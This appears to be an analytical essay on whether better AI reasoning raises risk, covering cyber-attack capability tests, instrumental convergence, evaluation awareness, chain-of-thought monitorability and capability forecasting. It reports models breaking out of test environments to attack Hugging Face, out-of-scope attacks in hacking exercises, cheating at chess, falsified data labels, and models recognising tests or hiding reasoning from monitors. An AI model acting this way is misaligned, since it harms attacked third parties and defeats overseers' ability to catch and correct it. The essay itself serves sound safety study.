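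A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The number of complete attacks can change sharply, because a small gain in reliability at each step can turn consistent failure into occasional success. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, and it rose by more than a third from Opus 4.6 to the first version of Mythos Preview.

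These were easy targets because the model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The case supports the generality argument mainly because Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work.

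Only Anthropic can check what went into the training, and the word "explicitly" leaves some room for interpretation. Coding is also closely related to hacking, since someone who understands a program well enough to repair it already understands most of what they need to break it. The spread of skill from coding to hacking is good evidence that a developer can create a dangerous ability without aiming to, but weaker evidence that the same training would help with, say, growing a virus.

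Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts some critics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair objection to alarm about one particular model. But if two companies' general-purpose models reached similar hacking skill within a short time, the skill is more likely to come with general progress. The absence of a catastrophe bears on the other part of the argument, whether a lack of skill had been holding attackers back.

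### The wet-lab trial

The best evidence against a simple version of the argument comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without a teacher, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

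The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. Models that beat experts on written biology tests had not visibly helped novices finish the tasks.

The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days earlier. Its members also got further through the steps of most tasks. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a modest benefit best, but they are also compatible with slight harm or with more than a doubling.

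The trial could have missed a real effect on the core tasks because so few people in either group finished them. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a study of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, including the then-new GPT-5, which participants got partway through, and stronger models have since replaced them. The result therefore gives little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

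The study does show where the generality argument can fail. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The models also often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices could not recognise the errors. Better reasoning might fix those errors, but it would help less with poor manual technique and not at all with obtaining materials, which the researchers supplied.

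### From mathematics to dangerous fields

The recent gains have been most striking in mathematics, where Mills reported hundreds of proofs and a presented proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann proof remains a claim until other mathematicians have worked through it, or until someone has rewritten it in a formal language that lets a program check every step. But the argument about danger does not depend on it, because the gain in mathematical reasoning is very large if even half of the hundreds of lesser proofs are correct.

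It is less clear whether that gain carries over. One reason to think it does is that mathematics was the test most closely tied to the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, with a correlation of 0.96. Krakauer also found that, after subtracting the general factor, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). Because subtracting a general factor lowers the remaining correlations on average, these clearly positive ones suggest that hard mathematics is closer to hard science than to routine programming. However, the Claude models that were excellent at long computer tasks were ordinary at advanced mathematics. If skill at computer work can grow without mathematical skill, the reverse is presumably possible too.

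Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, so gains in reasoning may help more with hacking than with laboratory biology. Much of hacking can be checked in the same way, because an attack on a program either works or fails, and tools can confirm many flaws automatically. Carlini and colleagues recall sending the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, all of which turned out to be real. A model can make thousands of attempts and keep those that pass. In a biology laboratory, an attempt takes days, and a failed culture may not show what went wrong.

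Habits a model learns in mathematics, such as trying many approaches and catching its own errors, should then carry over best to fields with quick and reliable feedback. A team that sees a jump in a model's mathematical ability therefore has good reason to test its hacking ability next. The team has less reason to expect an equal jump in laboratory biology, although planning an experiment and diagnosing a failed one also require reasoning.

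### Instrumental convergence

The generality argument is mostly about people who use a model to do harm, but a separate argument is about what a capable model might do by itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers take special care, a sufficiently capable robot will resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off, and will try to acquire more computing power, because that helps it win. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

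The argument has this form:

1. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open, are useful for almost any final goal.
2. A system that plans better is better at noticing such means and at carrying them out.
3. Some AI systems pursue goals over many steps, and their training does not reliably stop them from using these means when they conflict with what people want.
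4. Therefore a gain in planning raises the risk that such systems resist control or take resources, whatever their final goals are.

If this argument is right, a researcher can worry about an AI system that plans better without knowing its goals. The argument doesn't assume that the system is malicious or that it pursues survival for its own sake.

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and they defined the power of a state s roughly as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

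POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over many possible reward functions, each representing a goal.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a hallway from which it can choose any of three other rooms. If each room has a different reward, assigned at random, the best room is behind the right door three times out of four. An agent that plans perfectly and cares enough about the future will therefore usually go right, even though nobody rewarded it for keeping its options open. Being switched off is like the left door because it leaves only one outcome. The theorems extend this counting argument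 to a wide class of environments with suitable symmetries. For any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of shuffling them among the outcomes make it optimal to keep more options.

The theorems describe optimal behaviour, and no existing model behaves optimally. They also assume that the agent can see the full state of a finite world. Most importantly, they count how many possible goals lead to a behaviour, while developers don't pick goals at random. A developer who puts a large reward in the left-hand room gets an agent that goes left. The result therefore gives a reason to expect the problem when nobody has designed against it, but not a probability that a trained model will have it.

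Alex Turner, who led that work, later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained system need not want reward or pursue anything consistently. A model could then become much better at planning when a user asks for a plan, without using that ability for any purpose of its own. This is probably the best objection to the whole argument. It loses some force as developers train models to work on long tasks by themselves, because that training rewards overcoming obstacles.

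The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like an example, since by OpenAI's account its models broke in to cheat on an evaluation, and a break-in would have been useful for many other aims. But the reported facts also fit a simpler explanation, in which training had rewarded cheating and the models had learned to cheat with whatever tools they had. Nothing published about the incident establishes that the models were trying to preserve themselves or gain lasting resources. The difference between these explanations matters for prediction, though it may not have mattered much to the people whose systems were attacked. A habit of cheating might disappear with better training, while a general tendency to acquire useful means would return under any goal that required long planning.

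### Faster AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. The modern argument requires much less than that:

1. Much AI research consists of work that reasoning models can do, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results.
2. A better reasoner does more of this work, so the next gain in capability comes sooner.
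3. Work on threat models, tests and defences does not speed up by as much.
4. Therefore a general gain leaves people less time to prepare for whatever the next models can do.

These premises do not involve any particular harm. A faster pace raises every risk that takes time to prepare for, including those nobody has described yet.

A simple formula shows why a model that is superb at part of the job may speed up the whole only modestly. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

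1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work ten times faster, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would only go twice as fast. In AI research, the work that stays slow includes waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips and deciding which results to believe. Each further improvement may also be harder to find than the one before, which would offset part of the gain.

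Measurements show rapid progress but not its cause. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether a new one had begun. For software tasks, AISI estimates from METR's data that the length has doubled steadily about every 4.2 months. If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, we would expect doubling times to shorten, and the steady rate for software shows no sign of this. The shorter doubling times for cyber tasks might be such a sign, but they could equally come from new training methods or larger budgets.

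The companies can see their own research directly, but their impressions need checking. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed that it had independently made several major research contributions. According to a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic says it followed up only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody announced.

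People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to discount reports from enthusiastic staff. It is also a reason to give some weight to Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress had not undergone a sustained doubling, since a company selling AI has little to gain from understating what its models can do.

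A speed-up well short of doubling could still matter to a safety team. If research goes a third faster, a capability that was twelve months away arrives in nine. A team that needs ten months to write a threat model and build a test for that capability would then finish a month late instead of two months early.

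## Why might better reasoning weaken the checks on a model?

Developers have often argued that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm. Once better reasoning makes a model strong enough to do such harm, they have to rely on other checks, such as behavioural tests and monitoring of the chain of thought, and better reasoning may weaken those as well. A researcher can then worry about a new model without having a particular harm in mind, because the developer no longer has good grounds for calling it safe.

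### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. A control argument holds that the robber is in jail, and for an AI system this means restrictions such as monitoring and isolated computers. A trustworthiness argument holds that the robber doesn't steal. An inability argument holds that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if the robber wants it. For an AI system, the argument goes like this:

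1. A red team, whose job is to look for ways of causing harm, lists the strategies that users or the model could try.
2. The team designs safe stand-ins, called proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after researchers train it on demonstrations of them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
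5. The model will stay unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at thinking of harmful strategies, compared with users and with the model itself.
7. Therefore the model cannot cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting.

As the model's ability rises, it starts to pass the proxy tasks, and step 3 visibly fails. Step 6 can fail unnoticed, because a model that reasons better than its testers may find a strategy not on their list. The proxy tasks would then test for the wrong things, and the harm would be an unspecified risk.

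*Safety Cases* rates the inability argument as strong evidence except for systems that could automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy. When the paper came out in 2024, evaluations strongly suggested that existing systems could not escape to an unmonitored server. A little over two years later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case with an expiry condition. The sketch allows a margin for a year of better prompting and software tools and for some further training, and it requires a new safety case once a system has used up that margin. A general gain in reasoning could use it up before anyone has identified a new dangerous ability.

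Some safety engineers consider the argument weak even while it holds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that developers call a system safe because they could not find problems with it at deployment. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. Evidence about design decisions might also stay valid longer than a list of failed tasks. But Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable AI systems, so it isn't clear which decisions would count as evidence of safety.

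Once a model's developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm, the developer needs evidence about how it behaves and whether people would catch it misbehaving. A model capable of harm may still be safe if it behaves well or is contained.

### Evaluation awareness

Good behaviour in tests is the usual evidence that a model is trustworthy, but this evidence is weaker if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Over one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

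Some of the 2026 figures are much higher, although the rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of coding tasks from the company's own staff, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

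A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction a of all tests. Then

misbehaviour seen in tests = (1 − a) × r

If a model recognises the test in 41.1% of test runs and behaves well in all of those, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.7 times the rate testers observe. That difference would hardly matter if misbehaviour were very rare. If the model recognises the test in 90% of runs, the true rate is ten times the observed rate, and if it recognises every test, testers observe no misbehaviour, however badly it behaves in use. Researchers estimate how often the model recognises tests by reading its chain of thought, so they miss any run in which it recognised the test without writing that it had.

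OpenAI checked whether awareness explained Astra's good results in the coding simulation, where it received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company excluded every case with written signs of awareness in either model, the difference was still about 57%. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When another model was given a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

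In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because it had only three days for testing and references to being tested appeared too often in Astra's reasoning.

Overstating a model's danger may be just as bad as understating it. AISI found that Astra's reasoning in simulated hacking exercises often addressed whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the exercises exaggerate the danger. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

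### Chain-of-thought monitorability

A control argument depends on people or software noticing when a model misbehaves. Watching what the model does is often enough to catch a very destructive action. But if a model does poorly on safety research, the cause could be lack of ability, an honest mistake or deliberate underperformance, and its actions might look the same in each case.

The chain of thought can help to tell these apart because much of a model's reasoning on hard problems passes through text. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Pachocki adds that if developers reward only the outcome and not the written steps, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in them. He says OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought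 from users mainly to protect it from training pressure that could create such an incentive.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It had around forty authors, including Pachocki and researchers from several competing companies, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it.

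Korbak later explained this fragility in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Long training by trial and error may make a model's written reasoning drift from readable English, and models already use some words in odd ways. Developers may also train a model to produce nice-looking reasoning, which would make that reasoning unreliable as evidence.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a way to measure the problem. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. For example, researchers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint changed the answer. The score is essentially

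g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

When OpenAI ran these tests, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. In a few tests it remained, because something the researchers had introduced shifted Astra's answers while its written reasoning gave a plausible but unrelated justification. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw both actions and reasoning, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse.

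OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the most important facts about the launch, alongside the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. It also offers some reassurance, reporting that the most worrying results came mainly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, and that the company saw no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text.

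Pachocki gives three reasons why the check is weakening. A model's reasoning is now mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so they find it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own chain of thought and manipulating it. And better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

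The models' control over their chains of thought rose abruptly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models had little control over what they wrote there, even when told that someone was monitoring them, and that further training reduced this control. It concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring for the time being. In the September tests, researchers asked models to follow a rule about their written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control had also grown during training. The March conclusion may well have been right about the models OpenAI had studied, but it was out of date within six months.

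### Unwritten reasoning

Unwritten reasoning is reasoning a model does inside its network without producing text. To measure it, AISI gave models competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. It then estimated how long a person would need to solve problems that each model got right half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high.

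The outside study *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 benchmarks and estimated its time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That range involves some guesswork, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary harder ones and assumed it would fail them all. Without this assumption, the best estimate for short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. The raw scores are easier to interpret. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 39% for GPT-5.5, and scored 89% on graduate-level science questions, up from 64%. Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had forecast that the time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

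An estimate in minutes of mathematics does not convert neatly into minutes of planning. One commenter on the estimate argued that even four minutes would be plenty of time for a person to ask whether to escape and which harmless-looking steps might help. Another replied that an hour is not enough to plan an ambitious project or get past competent monitoring, but still found the trend extremely concerning. The two disagreed mostly about how competent the companies are.

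An ordinary model sends each token through its layers once. A looped model runs some of the layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so it can do more work without writing. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts who were alarmed by Astra's use of this technique. They feared that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. According to TNW, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

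Nobody had shown that looped models caused harm. The critics could ask for restraint without a threat model because, whatever a future model might do, people would be less likely to notice it in time. Feakins and colleagues reach a similar position from ordinary safety engineering. They suggest that managers consider the potential harms of a new architecture before anyone builds it, giving the example of a design that performs better but obscures its reasoning.

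The cause of the drop in monitorability is still disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct training pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the model's greater control over it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that general ability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have changed. The drop is larger than earlier trends suggested, apparently nobody predicted it, and the March study had found that training reduced control. One possible cause is the pretraining data, which may now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought.

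The essay's author would prefer OpenAI to be at fault for the drop in monitorability, since the company could then correct it. If monitorability falls simply because models become more intelligent, every developer will have the same problem. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing how OpenAI trained the model.

### Reward signals

A reward or test score is also a check, because a developer who sees a high score infers that the model did the task. The inference fails if the model can get a high score in other ways, and a model that reasons better will find more of them.

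Bondarenko and colleagues tested this with chess in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). They gave models access to a computer and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. The models could play properly or cheat by interfering with the game. Without any hint from the researchers, the reasoning model o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in more than 10%. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Overall, o1-preview won about 6% of its games by cheating.

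However, cheating did not rise steadily with reasoning ability. During the study o1-preview began to cheat less, possibly because OpenAI had updated it, and o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, never tried to cheat. The models also had no honest way to win. A model that could beat Stockfish would have no reason to cheat, so greater ability can reduce cheating as well as increase it. But developers give stronger models harder tasks, some of which the models will be unable to complete.

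After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, Astra's reasoning during this test often included the possibility that the task was intentionally impossible, so part of the improvement may be due to evaluation awareness.

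Astra did worse in AISI's simulated hacking exercises. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports further results, in which Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for these runs. OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour in situations resembling the Hugging Face attack but not everywhere.

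### Safety gains from better reasoning

Reasoning models have also made some safety work easier. With earlier models, developers mostly had to judge a model by its output alone. Guan and colleagues report that monitoring chains of thought is effective for detecting misbehaviour. Even in the Astra tests, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although the model writes in a compressed style and uses more phrases with no clear meaning.

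Developers can also train a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts, a method they call deliberative alignment. In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, this training reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for the reasoning model o3. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the researchers found that models behaved better when their reasoning mentioned being tested, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

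The 2026 evidence suggests that better reasoning is weakening the checks, even though it mostly shows models behaving better. In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning more often mentioned being tested, and its chain of thought revealed less about what it was doing. These two problems make each other worse, because researchers detect evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less there can appear less aware of tests than it is.

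Most of this evidence comes from one company's models, and the decline may be reversible. OpenAI is trying to reverse it and is looking into alternatives, including monitors that examine activity inside the network instead of the text. It expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not given a figure for that limit.

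## Can researchers predict which abilities a stronger model will have?

Apparently nobody predicted how much harder Astra would be to monitor than earlier models. Researchers can predict a stronger model's average error quite accurately, and its average score on a broad set of tests roughly. They are much worse at predicting particular abilities, and they cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

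### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that log-perplexity fell along a regular curve as they added computing power, data and weights. Researchers now usually write the curve for computing power as

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here L is the log-perplexity and C is the computing used in training. L∞ is the error that would remain however much computing a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants a and α by fitting the curve to smaller models. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in C shrinks the rest of the error, L − L∞, by the same proportion. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05, which makes each reduction about 11%.

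The curve is probably smooth because it averages over an enormous number of predictions. A model may suddenly learn to match a closing bracket to its opening one, but brackets make up little of the text, and thousands of small gains at different times add up to a steady decline in prediction error.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final log-perplexity on internal code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Log-perplexity changes smoothly with computing because it is an average, but the average doesn't show what a model has learned. A drop of 0.01 could mean that the model got better at guessing the names of variables or at following a long proof.

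### The dispute over emergence

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One example was GPT-3 models adding three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion weights got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was awkward for society, because predictable general progress encourages companies to build larger models while nobody can predict what those models will do.

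Later that year, Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They also noted that strict scoring might create some of the jumps, because a model gets no credit for an answer that is mostly right.

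In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mainly argue that apparent jumps in ability can result from how tests are scored. They found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the GPT-3 models' scores rose smoothly with model size. They also used larger test sets and found that some of the smaller models could already solve a few of the problems.

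The arithmetic behind their argument is simple. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole. If mistakes are independent, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

On a 50-step task, a model that is 90% reliable per step finishes 0.5% of the time. At 95% it finishes about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. A tester who gave the 90% model twenty attempts would most likely see no successes and might record that the model could not do the task, even if a 99% model two versions later would succeed more often than not.

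A tester who had recorded the success rate for each step would have expected the improvement, so at least some jumps are foreseeable. The forecast would still be rough. Someone who expects 98% reliability per step when the true figure is 99% will predict a 36% chance of finishing the task instead of 60%. Real tasks also have steps of unequal difficulty, and a model that can recover from mistakes does better than the formula implies. It is also easier to find a smoothly rising measure in hindsight than to choose the right one beforehand.

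A sudden jump in how often a model completes a task can be dangerous even if its reliability on each step improves smoothly. A criminal who wants to take over a network gets little from a model that completes 31 of 32 steps, so the change that matters to the victim is from almost never finishing to usually finishing. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some surprising jumps came from how researchers measured abilities, which is good news for testers, but they did not claim that models could have no emergent abilities.

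Their method also requires somebody to have thought of the task, because a tester can't break an attack into 50 steps and measure each one without first knowing which attack to test. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that in late 2026 US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and that several large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. The details were unclear, including what part AI had played. If AI was responsible, the surprise was mainly about timing, because people have long worried about codebreaking. It would be harder to prepare for an ability that nobody had thought to test, and changing the scoring rule would not have revealed it.

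### How good have forecasts been?

OpenAI also tried to predict a practical ability of GPT-4 before training had finished. It used results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. The forecast was mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI could make this forecast because it had chosen the problems in advance and a program could check the answers.

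Average scores across a set of tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in computing. The predictions missed by about 6 percentage points for the average of a set of hard tasks, but typically by 18 points for individual tasks. A safety team that wants to know whether the next model can do one dangerous thing is forecasting a single task, and an 18-point error could easily make it misjudge whether the model will cross a threshold.

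Human forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model actually solved about 50%. More recently, the researchers who measured Astra's unwritten reasoning found that it had probably already passed the level they had forecast for 2028.

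In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that well-known forecasts have exaggerated what AI can do in real work. Many of them extend METR's chart of the length of task models can complete, measured in human working time. Naam compared these forecasts with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He thinks this is because tests favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. The company data may also be biased, since staff choose which work to give a model and could be giving it harder work as it improves. Still, he is right that predicting test scores is not enough to predict what people can get done.

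Equal increases on a capability scale also may not represent equal increases in ability. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, to IQ. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100, because the distances between scores depend on the assumptions of whoever built the scale. Two measures that both seem to show progress speeding up in 2024 may therefore share a flaw instead of confirming each other.

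### *Perplexity and Intelligence*

Pachocki wants developers to watch log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because it has stayed useful while tests have been replaced. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, he describes pretraining as creating an intelligence whose abilities nobody designed. Later training, prompting and tools draw out particular abilities. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples. He argues that testing either model on today's hard problems would be pointless, but that researchers can still measure how well it predicts text.

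The table sets his figures beside the typical probability each implies for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
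| 0.68 to 0.70 (a future model) | About 50% | New abilities he cannot name |

Small differences in loss compound over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than a model with a loss of 0.99 does. No particular change in ability has to occur when the typical probability per token reaches one half.

For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics. When the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a single staff chat thread. Pachocki found this "deeply surreal", and he thinks something similar could happen in research on pretraining itself as soon as 2027. Better pretraining methods would then lower log-perplexity further and produce models that are even better at finding such methods. He expects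 AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to keep up with these improvements.

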